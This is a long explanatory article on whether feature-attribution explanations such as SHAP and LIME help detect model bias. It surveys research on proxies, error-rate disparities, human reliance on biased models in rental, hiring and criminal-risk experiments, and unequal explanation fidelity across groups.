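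A model can infer a sensitive feature from other data without its developers intending or noticing it. Dwork and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Jernigan and Mistree, which predicted whether men on Facebook were gay from the sexual orientation of their male friends. Deleting a man's own stated orientation would not have hidden it. A model trained on months of someone's online activity could pick up many such clues.

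Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, object to removing proxies along with the sensitive feature. They argue that nearly every commonly used input is at least partly correlated with group membership, and that some strongly correlated inputs, such as education in hiring, may be legitimate. The survey *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) cites several studies in which removing only the sensitive feature made models less accurate and several in which it failed to reduce discrimination.

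Correlated inputs also make the attributions harder to interpret. Deck and colleagues warn that LIME and SHAP do not account for correlations. This is true of LIME when it makes altered copies of an input, and of SHAP when it assumes that inputs are independent. In these cases, both methods test the model on unrealistic examples. For instance, LIME might delete "she" from a biography but leave "her".

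Sonna and Grastien prove that when the data contain a proxy in their strict sense, two models can make the same decision about every real person even though only one of them uses the protected feature. Their German credit data include no single women borrowing to buy a car, so a rule that approves single people who want a car loan approves the same applicants as a rule that approves single men who want one. If SHAP treats the features as independent, it gives gender zero attribution for the first rule and a positive share for the second, only because it also evaluates both rules on single women who want a car loan, and the data contain no such applicants.

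The strict version of SHAP, which accounts for correlations between inputs, gives both rules the same scores. But it can give gender a nonzero score even in a model that never uses it. With the first hiring model, every woman would get a deduction of 0.075 for gender, including the 30 whom the model accepts. This deduction is a useful hint that women do worse under the model, but it doesn't help a recruiter find the 20 wrongful rejections.

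### When the groups themselves differ

A disparity can arise even when a model estimates everyone's chances correctly. Suppose a lender approves anyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying, and its model gives each applicant's true chance.

| | 90% chance of repaying | 40% chance of repaying | Would repay | Wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 men | 50 | 50 | 45 + 20 = 65 | 20 (31%) |
| 100 women | 20 | 80 | 18 + 32 = 50 | 32 (64%) |

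Gender adds nothing to these predictions, so the model can leave it out without losing accuracy. The lender applies the same standard to everyone, but its wrongful refusal rate is 33 percentage points higher for women because more of them fall below the cut-off. It also approves 50% of men but only 20% of women. To bring women's wrongful refusal rate down to the men's without changing any decisions about men, the lender would have to use gender and approve about 42 of the 80 women with a 40% chance of repaying. About 25 of those 42 would default.

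Corbett-Davies and Goel conclude from cases like this that unequal error rates are a poor test of fairness. They usually prefer to estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and then treat people with similar risks alike. They argue that forcing error rates to match can mean treating some safe applicants in one group as risky and some risky applicants in the other as safe. They would not consider the 33-point disparity in the loan example evidence of discrimination.

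Their argument challenges error-rate disparity as a measure of fairness, but it doesn't support checking explanations for gender instead. Accurate estimates may require gender, because the same fact can indicate different risks for different groups. In Broward County, Florida, courts used a risk score called COMPAS that ignored gender. Women with a score of seven reoffended less than 50% of the time, while men with the same score reoffended more than 60% of the time. Women with a seven reoffended about as often as men with a five. A judge who relied on the score would therefore detain some women who posed less risk than men the judge released. Wisconsin uses separate tools for men and women to avoid this problem.

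Ignoring a sensitive feature can lead to worse decisions in other fields too. Dwork and colleagues imagine a group whose most talented students go into engineering, while the most talented students outside the group go into finance. An organisation that looks for talent among economics students, and ignores group membership, would choose the wrong members of that group even if it selected the right number. In medicine, *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) finds that estimates of diabetes risk based on age and body mass index are more accurate when they also use race or ethnicity. Leaving out race makes both Asian and white patients measurably worse off.

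Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) argue in *Algorithmic Fairness* that a preference for fairness should affect how an organisation uses its predictions, for example by setting different thresholds for different groups, but not how it makes them. In their data on college admissions, including variables such as race could improve both equity and efficiency. A SHAP chart for such a model could attribute part of a prediction to race, and a reviewer who took that as evidence of unfairness would be objecting to a use of race that helped the disadvantaged group.

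These arguments assume that the recorded outcomes are accurate, which is often doubtful. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that police arrest Black and white people at different rates for the same minor offences. A model that predicts arrests can therefore overstate the risk posed by Black defendants, and adding race as an input could make this worse. An attribution doesn't show whether the model's use of race corrects an error or repeats it.

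### What one person's explanation reveals about a group

Under the first hiring model, a rejected man and a rejected woman get identical explanations, with −0.75 for the career gap and zero for gender. Neither shows that the model rejects 5 qualified men and 20 qualified women. A recruiter could discover this without the explanations, by counting the qualified men and women the model rejected.

In *Can Explainable AI Explain Unfairness?*, Alikhademi, Drobina and Richardson (2021) checked whether LIME and three other methods of explaining models had a list of functions useful for detecting bias. They did not test how well the functions worked. LIME could identify influential inputs, but it had no function for examining sensitive attributes, comparing accuracy between groups or explaining the model as a whole.

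One example uses COMPAS data. LIME attributed one defendant's "high risk" label to prior offences, time in jail and age. In a simpler model of the same data, being African American was one of the two strongest influences towards a "high risk" label. The results come from different models, so they don't contradict each other, but a reviewer who saw only the LIME explanation would have had no reason to consider race.

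Dwork and colleagues describe how a decision-maker can also use individual cases to mislead people deliberately. A bank accused of refusing loans to a minority could purposely refuse an obviously better-qualified applicant from the majority, then point to that refusal to appear to refute every charge of discrimination. They add that redundant encoding makes the already difficult task of explaining decisions even harder.

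### The objection that using gender is wrong in itself

Some people would object to the second hiring model even though its error rates are equal. It wrongly rejects five women. If career gaps are equally common among women who pass and fail the test, three of the five have no gap, and the model would have accepted them if they had been men. SHAP would show each of these three a deduction of 0.25 for gender. They could reasonably complain that the company judged them by a different standard, even though the same model accepts 18 women whom the gap rule would have rejected.

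This objection is about how the company makes its decisions, so it concerns procedural fairness. An attribution is much better evidence about procedure than about outcomes. If the rule is that gender must play no part, a nonzero share for gender under the independence version of SHAP shows that the model responds to gender. A share of zero is less conclusive, because the model may be using a proxy for gender.

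Banning sensitive features is not enough even for procedural fairness. Deck and colleagues cite six components of it that the psychologist Gerald Leventhal proposed in 1980: consistency, accuracy, ethicality, representativeness, bias suppression and correctability. Feature attributions may help with bias suppression, but correctability, for example, requires a way to appeal. Deck and colleagues also note, following Binns, that ignoring sensitive features means treating differences between groups as the result of personal choices. If women have more career gaps because they do more childcare, the first model's equal treatment of gaps is also disputable.

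American law contains both ideas. Under the Constitution, courts require strong justification for government decisions that classify people by race or gender. Title VII also covers employment practices that look neutral but have an unjustified adverse effect on a protected group. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against a company's high-school diploma requirement for promotion because it excluded many Black employees and had little to do with job performance. The first hiring model's gap rule could be vulnerable for the same reason, although the Justice Department now takes a narrower view of Title VII. The second model would be open to challenge because it treats men and women differently.

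Courts have sometimes accepted the use of a protected characteristic. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's highest court allowed a sentencing tool that considered gender, on the grounds that this promoted accuracy, but it did not decide whether this violated equal protection. Supporters of race-aware models could once cite race-based affirmative action in universities as a precedent, but the US Supreme Court banned it in 2023 (Sirolly, Ma and Kanoria, 2025, *The Impact of Race-Blind and Test-Optional Admissions on Racial Diversity and Merit*). A model that uses race may therefore be unlawful even if it narrows a disparity.

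### Whether people object to the feature or to the harm

If people objected to sensitive features purely on principle, learning about the consequences should not change their minds. Nyarko, Goel and Sommers (2021), in *Breaking Taboos in Fair Machine Learning*, tested this with a representative sample of 1,009 US adults, along with 209 computer scientists and 249 lawyers. Participants chose between two tools for predicting whether defendants awaiting trial would endanger the public, one that used race and one that ignored it, or between equivalent tools for gender.

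With no further information, 90% of the general sample preferred the race-blind tool and 65% the gender-blind one. Many said that using race would be immoral. Other participants first read a short argument that blinding can harm the disadvantaged group. For race, they read that police often arrest Black men for minor violations but let white men go, so three prior arrests indicate less danger when the defendant is Black. These participants' average preference was close to zero on a scale from −3 (strongly prefer the blind tool) to +3 (strongly prefer the non-blind tool). The shift was clear for race (p < 0.001) and marginal for gender (p = 0.048), and was similar among computer scientists and lawyers.

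A third set of participants saw how many defendants each tool would release. Support for the tool that used race or gender rose with the share of Black or female defendants it released. People who learned that the race-specific tool would release fewer Black defendants answered almost exactly like people who had learned nothing, which suggests that most people already assume that using race will hurt Black defendants. Participants also chose which of two reasons for blinding was closer to their own. Only about a quarter to a third chose the reason about outcomes. The argument had a larger effect on them, but it also affected those who said that classifying people by race or gender was wrong in itself.

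The passage was one-sided and said that the blind tool "discriminates", so some of the shift may reflect persuasion rather than settled views. Nyarko and colleagues also cite a 2020 study by Harrison and others in which people generally preferred blind algorithms even when these led to unequal outcomes. Participants in both studies chose a policy and did not review individual cases.

Still, the results suggest one reason people may misread attributions. Someone who sees gender in an explanation may object because they assume it counts against women. With the second hiring model, that assumption would be wrong for most of the women whose treatment depends on their gender. No one in the study saw a feature-based explanation, so it is unknown whether correcting the assumption would change which recommendations people override.

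### Dividing a disparity among the inputs

Other methods, like the bias chart in the parole experiment, explain a disparity instead of an individual prediction. Deck and colleagues cite work by Begley and others (2020) and by Miroshnikov and others that extends feature-importance methods to measure how much each input contributes to unfairness.

For differences in average scores, ordinary SHAP values are enough to show the idea. Because each person's shares add up to their prediction, the difference between two groups' average predictions is the sum of the differences in their average shares:

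average score of men − average score of women = Σ ( average φᵢ among men − average φᵢ among women ).

In the first hiring model, the career gap feature contributes −0.75 for people who have a gap and +0.25 for everyone else. This contribution averages +0.15 among men and −0.15 among women, so the career gap accounts for the whole 30-point disparity and gender accounts for none of it.

The second model has no disparity because two effects cancel out. By the same calculation, the career gap contributes 15 points in favour of men, and gender contributes 15 points in favour of women. An auditor who saw only gender's contribution might recommend removing it, which would leave nothing to offset the effect of the career gap.

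Averages can miss other differences between groups. If women's scores are all near 0.5 while men's are spread evenly between 0 and 1, both groups average about 0.5, but only men clear a cut-off of 0.8. Miroshnikov and colleagues (2020), in *Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models*, therefore compare the whole distribution of scores using the Wasserstein distance. This is the smallest average change to one group's scores that would make their distribution match the other group's. If every woman's score were 0.1 lower than that of a corresponding man, the distance would be 0.1. For yes-or-no decisions, the distance is the difference in acceptance rates.

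Like SHAP, the method then treats the inputs as players in a game, but it divides up the model's bias instead of the prediction for one person. It measures the bias due to each combination of inputs and uses Shapley values to split the total among them, so the inputs' contributions add up to the total. It can also separate contributions to positive bias from contributions to negative bias.

A follow-up paper, *Model-agnostic bias mitigation methods with regressor distribution control for Wasserstein-based fairness metrics* (2021), shows that an input's contribution to a model's bias depends on both the input's own bias and how the model uses it. Height, for example, differs greatly between men and women but contributes nothing if the model ignores it. The paper also describes how contributions can offset one another, as they do in the second hiring model.

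These methods identify which inputs make outcomes unequal, which reviewers often try to learn from LIME or SHAP. But the result describes a population, and computing it requires data about many people and their group memberships. Explaining an error-rate disparity also requires knowing the correct decisions. In a real applicant pool, some people with career gaps would be unqualified, so a recruiter who knew that gaps caused the disparity would still have to work out which rejections to reverse. Participants in the loan experiment faced a similar difficulty even after learning which colleges were proxies for gender.

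An auditor can act on the same information more directly. If the company learned that its gap rule caused the 30-point disparity, it could drop the rule and give everyone the skills test instead. Wrongful rejections would fall from 25 to about 10, and no one would have to find them one at a time.

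## Do explanations make people resist a biased model or follow it?

A reviewer who sees race or gender in an explanation may take that as a reason to reject the recommendation or as a useful fact about the case. In the biography experiment, people who saw gendered highlights overrode the model more often. But in the loan experiment, people who saw gender in the chart approved fewer women. A third experiment, on rental housing, used SHAP itself, and its participants also leaned towards following the model.

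### Bidding for rentals with SHAP

Wang, Liang and Yin (2023), in *The Effects of AI Biases and Explanations on Human Decision Fairness*, asked Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to act as travel agents bidding for one-night stays in New York. For each listing, participants saw a client's budget of $200 or $250 and 21 details, including the host's race, but not the host's asking price. A bid below the asking price earned nothing, and a bid at or above it earned half the difference between the budget and the bid, so the best bid was exactly the asking price. The researchers later converted these earnings into a small cash bonus.

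The listings came from Airbnb, where white hosts charged $197 a night on average and Black hosts $137. Some of this gap reflected differences between the properties. Among listings matched on size, neighbourhood, reviews and similar details, white hosts charged $162 on average and Black hosts $135.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to a control group with no AI or to one of four groups that saw a model's prediction of each asking price. These four groups differed in whether the model had low or high bias and whether its predictions came with an explanation. Both models were linear regressions, but the researchers trained the low-bias one to give Black and white hosts nearly the same distribution of predicted prices. The explanation coloured each detail of the listing by its SHAP value, with red for details that raised the predicted price, blue for those that lowered it, and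 darker shades for larger effects. With the high-bias model, the colouring consistently showed that having a Black host reduced the prediction by a relatively large amount.

Participants bid on ten listings with this help and then on ten more without it. Each set included two very similar listings with hosts of different races. After participants bid on the first of these, the researchers told them that it had become unavailable but that there was a similar one nearby with a host of another race. They also showed participants their earlier bid, which made the two listings easy to compare.

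Wang and colleagues measured each person's disparity as

average of (bid ÷ budget) for Black hosts − average of (bid ÷ budget) for white hosts.

This measure applies demographic parity to prices. A value of −0.05 means bids to Black hosts were lower by 5% of the budget, or $10 on a budget of $200. The table gives median disparities for bids participants made with the AI's help.

| Participants | Matched pair | All ten listings |
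|---|---|---|
| Low-bias model | −0.008 | −0.004 |
| High-bias model | −0.032 | −0.082 |
| Either model, no explanation | 0 | −0.011 |
| Either model, with SHAP | −0.036 | −0.023 |

People given the high-bias model treated Black hosts significantly worse than people given the low-bias model (p < 0.001 on both measures). SHAP also increased the disparity against Black hosts, on the matched pair (p = 0.032) and on all ten listings (p = 0.025). On a $200 budget, the difference between the medians is about $7 for the matched pair and $2.40 across all the listings.

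This is modest evidence of harm. The two tests share data, because the matched pair is part of the ten listings, and both combine data from the two models. When Wang and colleagues compared the groups in pairs on the matched listings, the two high-bias groups, one with SHAP and one without, did not differ significantly. They also excluded 219 of the 678 participants, some for failing attention checks and some for bidding under $20, and the AI's advice could have affected those bids. Even so, nothing in the results suggests that seeing race in the explanation made people resist the model.

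Participants' bids were still less biased than the model's predictions. But people without AI bid about equally for Black and white hosts, so the high-bias model introduced a disparity.

### Whether following the model paid

Participants may have had a financial reason to follow the model. Suppose a host would accept $130 and the client's budget is $200. A bid of $130 earns the participant $35, a bid of $160 earns $20, and a bid of $120 earns nothing. Because Black hosts in the data charged less, even for similar listings, a participant who learned this from the SHAP colouring could earn more by bidding lower on their listings. Someone who guessed every price perfectly would probably have a disparity too. As in the loan experiment, accuracy conflicted with parity, and here participants were paid only for accuracy.

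Yet participants do not seem to have deliberately based their bids on race. After the AI's help ended, the five groups no longer differed significantly in disparity, even though the pay rule stayed the same and anyone who had concluded that Black hosts accept less could have kept profiting from it. Wang and colleagues suggest that ten listings were too few to learn from, and that people couldn't tell whether the model's patterns were reliable because they got no feedback until the end. Participants seem more likely to have been adjusting their bids towards the number on the screen than to have formed a view about hosts.

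### Disparate interactions

A biased model can affect decisions even if people give its advice the same weight for everyone. People may also weigh the advice differently depending on whom it concerns, which Green and Chen (2019) identified as a separate source of unfairness. They use the term "disparate interactions" for responses to an algorithm that lead people to predict higher risk for Black defendants and lower risk for white ones.

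In their experiment, 554 people each estimated the chance that 25 criminal defendants would miss their trial or be arrested again before it. Some saw an algorithm's risk score and others did not. The algorithm did not use race, but everyone could see the defendant's race in the profile. When the score was higher than the estimate people made without it, seeing the score moved estimates 68% of the way towards it if the defendant was Black and 54% if the defendant was white (p = 0.02). When the score was lower, estimates moved about 60% of the way for both groups. People's estimates were higher than the score in 30% of predictions about Black defendants, compared with 22% for white defendants.

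Some of this came from participants counting the same facts twice. They raised their estimates for defendants with many prior convictions, although the score already included convictions, and Black defendants had more of them on average. Once Green and Chen accounted for such details, race was not significantly associated with how far participants departed from the score, but it was still associated with how much the score raised their estimates.

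Unequal influence doesn't always widen the gap in errors. Green and Chen found that seeing the score reduced the rate at which people wrongly rated defendants as high-risk. For both races, it closed about 39% of the distance to the algorithm's lower rate.

Wang and colleagues used a similar measure of influence for each bid:

influence = (bid − control bid) ÷ (AI's price − control bid),

where the control bid is the average for that listing among people without AI. A value of 0 means that the AI had no effect, and 1 means that the participant bid the AI's price. They then subtracted the average influence for white hosts from the average for Black hosts.

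Suppose people would bid $150 for each of two similar rentals without AI, and a biased model predicts $120 for the Black host's rental and $140 for the white host's.

| Influence of the AI | Bid to Black host | Bid to white host | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for both | $135 | $145 | $10 |
| 0.7 for both | $129 | $143 | $14 |
| 0.7 for Black host, 0.5 for white host | $129 | $145 | $16 |

An explanation could therefore widen the gap just by making people follow the model more, even if it didn't change how they treat race. If it made them follow the model more only for Black hosts, the gap would widen further.

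Wang and colleagues found clear evidence that model bias made the AI's influence unequal. When the AI's price was below the control bid, the median difference in influence between Black and white hosts was 0.092 with the high-bias model and −0.004 with the low-bias one (p < 0.001). The evidence that explanations also contributed is weaker, with a median difference of 0.045 with SHAP and 0 without (p = 0.061). Their conclusion that explanations work partly through disparate interactions is plausible but rests on this marginal result. They do not report whether SHAP raised the AI's overall influence, so the simpler route in the table's second row remains possible.

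In a follow-up experiment, *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), Green and Chen tested whether explanations could reduce the problem. They had 1,156 people make similar predictions about defendants under six conditions. In one, the score came with lists of the features that had raised or lowered it. These lists came from a feature attribution method other than LIME or SHAP. The researchers hoped that people would stop counting prior convictions again once they could see that the score already included them.

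The score raised people's estimates more for Black defendants than for white defendants in every arrangement that included it. When people also saw explanations, this difference was not statistically significant, but people still set their estimates further above the score for Black defendants than for white ones (p < 0.000001). Explanations did not improve accuracy over the score alone.

Having people make their own prediction before seeing the score helped more. The racial difference in their departures from the score fell from 2.3 percentage points to 0.6, and the racial difference in influence fell from 0.38 to 0.07. The two influence figures are not strictly comparable, because Green and Chen calculated influence differently when people predicted first, starting from each person's own first answer.

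### Why an explanation might win agreement

Wang and colleagues suggest that explanations helped people "justify" the model's bias as a hidden pattern in the data. On this account, people take blue shading behind the host's race as evidence of a real pattern in the rental market. Goyal and colleagues interpreted their loan results similarly. If this interpretation is right, an explanation that names a sensitive feature can make biased advice more persuasive, because it gives people a reason that the prediction alone does not.

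People may instead treat any explanation as a sign that the model is competent, whatever the explanation contains. If so, irrelevant information should also increase their trust in the model. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, tested this with a model that predicted whether law graduates would pass the bar exam. The model used a single rule, predicting that Black men would fail and everyone else would pass. Because most people in the data passed, it was right 93.7% of the time, slightly less often than a model that predicted a pass for everyone (94.8%).

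The 83 participants each judged eight candidates. All saw each candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a note on who had built the model. One group saw only this, and a second also saw accuracy statistics. A third saw the statistics plus charts of the candidate's grades and other details, and short profiles of similar candidates. The added information was accurate, but none of it revealed the rule.

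The group with the most information agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others. It was also more likely to follow the model when the model was wrong (89.3% compared with 75.3%). Of the 28 people with the least information, 12 mentioned possible problems with race or gender. Fewer people in the other groups did so, and nobody fully worked out the rule.

This supports the competence account, but it isn't evidence against SHAP, because Correll and colleagues deliberately left out feature importance scores, which would have exposed the model's dependence on race and gender. The published figures also combine all the candidates, so they show that people relied more on a discriminatory model but don't show whether the gap between groups changed.

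People may also follow explained advice because checking it takes effort. Chen, Liao and colleagues describe research by Vasconcelos and others in which people weighed the effort of checking an explanation against the ease of deferring to the AI. An explanation that makes errors quick to find should therefore reduce over-reliance, which means following an AI when it is wrong. SHAP helps people check some things quickly, such as whether race lowered a predicted price, but it doesn't help them work out what the price should have been.

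*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports two studies in which participants often spent very little time on the explanations, especially when the AI's suggestion matched what they already thought. If this is common, reviewers will look least closely at biased recommendations that match their own stereotypes, even though the explanations might reveal the bias.

These accounts are compatible, and the rental experiment cannot distinguish between them. Testing whether SHAP widened the gap more with the high-bias model would not have distinguished between them either, because both accounts predict that it would. The justification account predicts this because only that model's explanations showed a large deduction for race, and the competence account predicts it because relying more on a more biased model also produces a larger gap. A better test would keep the biased model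 and replace its SHAP colouring with equally detailed but irrelevant information.

### Showing similar cases instead of features

In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked 26 participants, most of them experienced with machine learning, to think aloud as they made decisions. Half judged whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, and half guessed people's professions from online biographies. Each participant judged 16 cases alone, then judged the same cases again with an AI's predictions, 10 of which were correct.

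For half of these cases, LIME showed how much each feature contributed, as a bar chart for incomes and as coloured words for biographies. For the other half, participants saw the two most similar cases from the model's training data, with the model's prediction and the correct answer for each.

People made no better decisions with LIME explanations than they did alone, and they over-relied on the AI when it was wrong. When they saw similar cases instead, they over-relied less and did better than either they or the AI did alone.

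The recordings suggest some reasons. Participants overrode the AI when they had a strong view of the right answer, when something in the explanation looked wrong, or when they saw signs that the AI was unreliable on that kind of case. One participant rejected a prediction about a truck driver's income because they knew that some drivers earn well. Participants without a strong view searched the explanation for a mistake and tended to accept the prediction if they found none. A bar chart showed what the model had weighed but not whether the answer was right, so it gave them little to find. A similar case that the model had got wrong was a much clearer warning.

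LIME's highlights also seemed to interfere with people's own reading. One participant said the highlights led to less thinking, and another described scanning the pink and blue words instead of reading the text. This may affect fairness because someone who reads only the highlighted words is less likely to notice a qualification that the model ignored.

The sample was small, and Chen and colleagues did not measure disparities between groups. Everyone who saw the AI's predictions also saw some kind of explanation, so the experiment can't show whether LIME increased over-reliance beyond what the predictions alone would have caused. Chen and colleagues note that Wang and Yin had earlier found the opposite, with similar cases working less well than feature-based explanations. The details of the display probably matter. Correll and colleagues also showed similar candidates, but with their real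 exam results instead of the model's predictions, which hid the fact that the model would have failed every Black man among them.

### Explanations that cite only qualifications

*When Bias Backfires* (Kuhl and Bush, 2025) studied biased hiring advice that came with respectable-sounding reasons. It analysed the choices of 294 people who acted as hiring managers. Each person chose between two candidates 60 times, first 20 times without AI, then 20 times with its recommendations, and then 20 times without it again. Participants saw each candidate's photograph and scores for experience, education, references and soft skills. Whenever a pair included a man and a woman, the AI recommended the man to some participants and the woman to others, regardless of the candidates' scores.

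Half the participants also saw a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change that would have reversed the recommendation. A typical one was that the AI would have chosen candidate B if B's education had been higher. B's education score was lower, but the explanation was false because the AI would have favoured the same gender anyway. An accurate SHAP chart would have attributed the recommendation to gender.

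Across the four groups, people followed the AI between 63% and 75% of the time, and explanations made no significant difference to how often they did so (p = 0.123). The explanations also didn't expose the model's bias, as only eight of the 294 participants reported noticing any systematic bias.

Kuhl and Bush compared each person's preference for men before they used the AI and after it was gone, counting only pairs with equal total scores, which left 130 participants. People who had seen no explanations moved towards the gender that the AI had favoured, while people who had seen explanations moved away from that gender. The difference was significant (p = 0.003).

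Kuhl and Bush suggest that the explanations triggered reactance, the tendency to resist pressure, perhaps because people sensed the bias without being able to name it. This is hard to confirm because so few people reported noticing any bias. The reversal also needs replication, since each group had only 31 to 37 people and the number of tied pairs was limited. Even if it replicates, it may not mean that explanations make people fairer. People who had used an AI biased towards men came to favour women more than before, and people who had used one biased towards women came to favour men, so the explanations may have replaced one preference with another. In the rental experiment, by contrast, no effect remained once the AI's help ended.

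### What separates resisting from following

Making a sensitive feature obvious is not enough to make people resist a biased model. The rental experiment showed the host's race in colour and drew attention to it between the matched listings, yet SHAP still increased the disparity. A hiring study that did not focus on explanations, *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), found a similar pattern when it varied the racial bias in an AI's recommendations. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that people chose white and non-white applicants equally often with no AI or a neutral one, but followed moderate bias whichever group it favoured. When the bias was severe, they still chose the AI's preferred candidates about 90% of the time.

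In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), Wilson says that people were willing to accept the AI's biases "unless bias is obvious". The 90% figure suggests that they resisted only slightly even when the bias was obvious. Wilson and colleagues also found that people who considered the AI's recommendations poor or unimportant could still be swayed by them.

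Whether the feature seems relevant to the task may matter more. In the biography experiment, words such as "she" had no obvious bearing on whether someone was a professor or a teacher, so using them seemed unreasonable as well as unfair. In the rental experiment, a lower price for a Black host's listing can seem like a real pattern in the market, even if an unfair one. The data fit this distinction, since gender predicted repayment in the loan experiment and race predicted price in the rental one. Gender did not predict occupation in the 12 biographies that counted, because each gender had as many professors as teachers.

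This could also explain why similar incentives had different effects. The biography experiment paid for correct answers too, but its participants had little reason to think that following gendered words would earn them more.

To resist a biased model, people also need other evidence to judge by. A biography contains evidence about the person's job, so a reader who distrusts the model can form an independent judgement. The right price for an unfamiliar rental is much harder to guess. The think-aloud study suggests that people who can't easily judge for themselves will usually accept the AI's answer unless they find a clear mistake. Bids also let people follow the model partway. Someone who would refuse to treat a woman's pronouns as a reason to call her a teacher might still lower a bid by $5 without feeling that they had endorsed the model's reasoning.

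People may need a reason to think about fairness. Wang and colleagues paid participants to predict prices and do not report telling them to treat hosts equally. In the loan experiment, participants who were given explanations improved parity only after they had answered questions about fairness and learned about the model's bias.

None of these experiments varied the incentives or instructions while keeping the model and the explanation the same. Researchers could do this with the rental task by paying some participants for predicting prices, as before, and others for bidding equally on matched listings, and showing SHAP to half of each group. If SHAP widened the gap under the first pay rule and narrowed it under the second, that would suggest that people use explanations to pursue whatever goal they already have. If it widened the gap under both, the justification and competence accounts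 would look stronger, and telling reviewers to be fair would probably not fix the problem.

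## Do explanations report a model's reasons equally well for every group?

Schoeffer and colleagues deliberately chose models that LIME could describe accurately for the biography experiment. The loan and rental experiments also used simple models. Banks and employers often use more complicated models, and explanations of these can be wrong about why the model made a recommendation. If the explanations are wrong more often for women than for men, a reviewer who treats everyone alike may still correct more of the model's mistakes about men.

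### Fidelity and stability

Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches the model. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measure it by treating the explanation as a small model in its own right. LIME's weighted sum gives each applicant a score, for example, so one can check whether that score leads to the same decision as the original model's. With B for the original model and E for the explanation,

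fidelity = (1/N) Σ L(B(xᵢ), E(xᵢ)),

where L is 1 if the two agree about person i and 0 if they don't. If LIME reproduces the model's decision for 95 of 100 men and 85 of 100 women, the fidelity gap is 10 percentage points.

An explanation method is stable if repeated runs on the same case give the same explanation. LIME's results can vary because it makes its altered copies at random. Suppose one run gives income +0.13 and gender −0.17, and the next gives +0.09 and −0.20. The scores have changed by 0.04 and 0.03, or 0.07 in total. In *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) average this total over several runs. They call this kind of stability "consistency" and use "stability" for whether similar people get similar explanations.

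Both properties could be worse for some groups. LIME's straight line fits well only where the model is nearly straight. A model trained on few members of a group may behave erratically between those examples. If the group's members vary a lot, the model may also need a more complicated pattern to fit them. In either case a line fits badly, and different random copies can produce different lines. In their survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) describe this as one of several ways explanations can become unequal.

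### How a fidelity gap could lead to unequal corrections

Dai and colleagues give the example of a diagnostic model that relies on irrelevant details, such as the name of the hospital. If the explanations reveal this for male patients but not for female patients, doctors will distrust the model only when they treat men.

The same could happen with loans. Suppose a model wrongly refuses 20 of 50 men who would repay and 20 of 50 women who would repay, always because of the branch where they applied. A careful officer overrides every refusal in which the explanation lists the branch as the main reason. The explanation lists the branch for 18 of the refused men but only 12 of the refused women. For the other eight women, it wrongly lists their debts as the main reason.

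| Applicants who would repay | Wrongly refused by the model | Corrected by the officer | Still refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 men | 20 (40%) | 18 | 2 (4%) |
| 50 women | 20 (40%) | 12 | 8 (16%) |

The final decisions have a 12-point disparity, even though the model's error rates were equal and the officer applied one rule to everyone. Women are still better off than they would be under the model alone. A fidelity gap could also reduce a disparity, if the group with the better explanations was the group the model wrongly refused more often.

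### Gaps in four datasets

Balagopalan and colleagues looked for fidelity gaps using datasets on income, law students, intensive-care patients and criminal defendants. For each dataset, they trained a logistic regression and a neural network. Neither model was given the person's sex or race. They explained the predictions with LIME, SHAP and two methods that summarise a whole model. The table gives LIME's average fidelity gap between groups, in percentage points.

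| Prediction | Groups | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Two sexes | 2.4 | 20.6 |
| Passing the bar exam | Five racial groups | 1.5 | 12.2 |
| Death in intensive care | Two sexes | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Reoffending | Two racial groups | 0.3 | 2.4 |

Most of the gaps were small, but two of the four neural networks had large ones. For the bar-exam network, LIME's fidelity for the worst-served racial group was 21.4 points below the overall average. An organisation that checked only average fidelity would miss this gap.

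The largest figure depends partly on the 0.5 cut-off, because LIME's score can be close to the model's but fall on the other side, which counts as a disagreement. When Balagopalan and colleagues instead measured how well LIME's scores separated the people the model accepted from those it rejected, the gap in the income data was 3 points.

SHAP had no gap between groups when it used every feature, because its shares always add up to the model's prediction. That doesn't establish that the shares describe the model's reasons correctly, since the two versions of SHAP can give gender different shares even though each version's shares add up exactly. Gaps did appear when the researchers limited SHAP to fewer features, as a developer might do to keep a loan officer's screen readable.

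In concurrent work, Dai and colleagues tested fidelity differently, by making small random changes to every feature except the five that the explanation ranked highest. If the prediction changed a lot, the explanation had missed something important. On this kind of test, SHAP had more significant fidelity gaps than any of the other five methods they examined, including LIME.

Across all their measures, Dai and colleagues found significant gaps between groups in 30 of 162 comparisons (18.5%), compared with about eight expected by chance. But only one of the 36 comparisons of repeated runs showed a significant gap, and in that case the explanations hardly varied for either group. The study therefore provides little evidence that repeated runs disagree more for some groups than for others.

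### Why the gaps arise

Small groups don't always get the worst explanations. In seven of Balagopalan and colleagues' 16 tests of the methods that summarise a whole model, fidelity was lowest for the largest group. Training the neural networks on equal numbers from each group roughly halved LIME's fidelity gap between groups in the bar-exam data, barely changed it in the income data and slightly increased it in the other two datasets.

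A later paper, *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), helps explain this. It measured LIME's fidelity for two groups on artificial data, changing one property of the data at a time. Reducing one group's share of the training data from 50% to 5% had little effect, and the gap in fidelity between the groups was at most 1.6 points. The gap reached about 4.5 points when the training data left out part of the group's normal range of values, as if a lender had data only on women with high incomes.

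The largest gap by far, nearly 28 points, occurred with a neural network when the same input related differently to the outcome in each group, for example if a career break predicted default for men but not for women. Logistic regression had much smaller gaps, probably because LIME's linear approximation suits a simple model better. These results suggest that collecting more data about a small group will help little if the new records leave out the same kinds of people as the existing ones.

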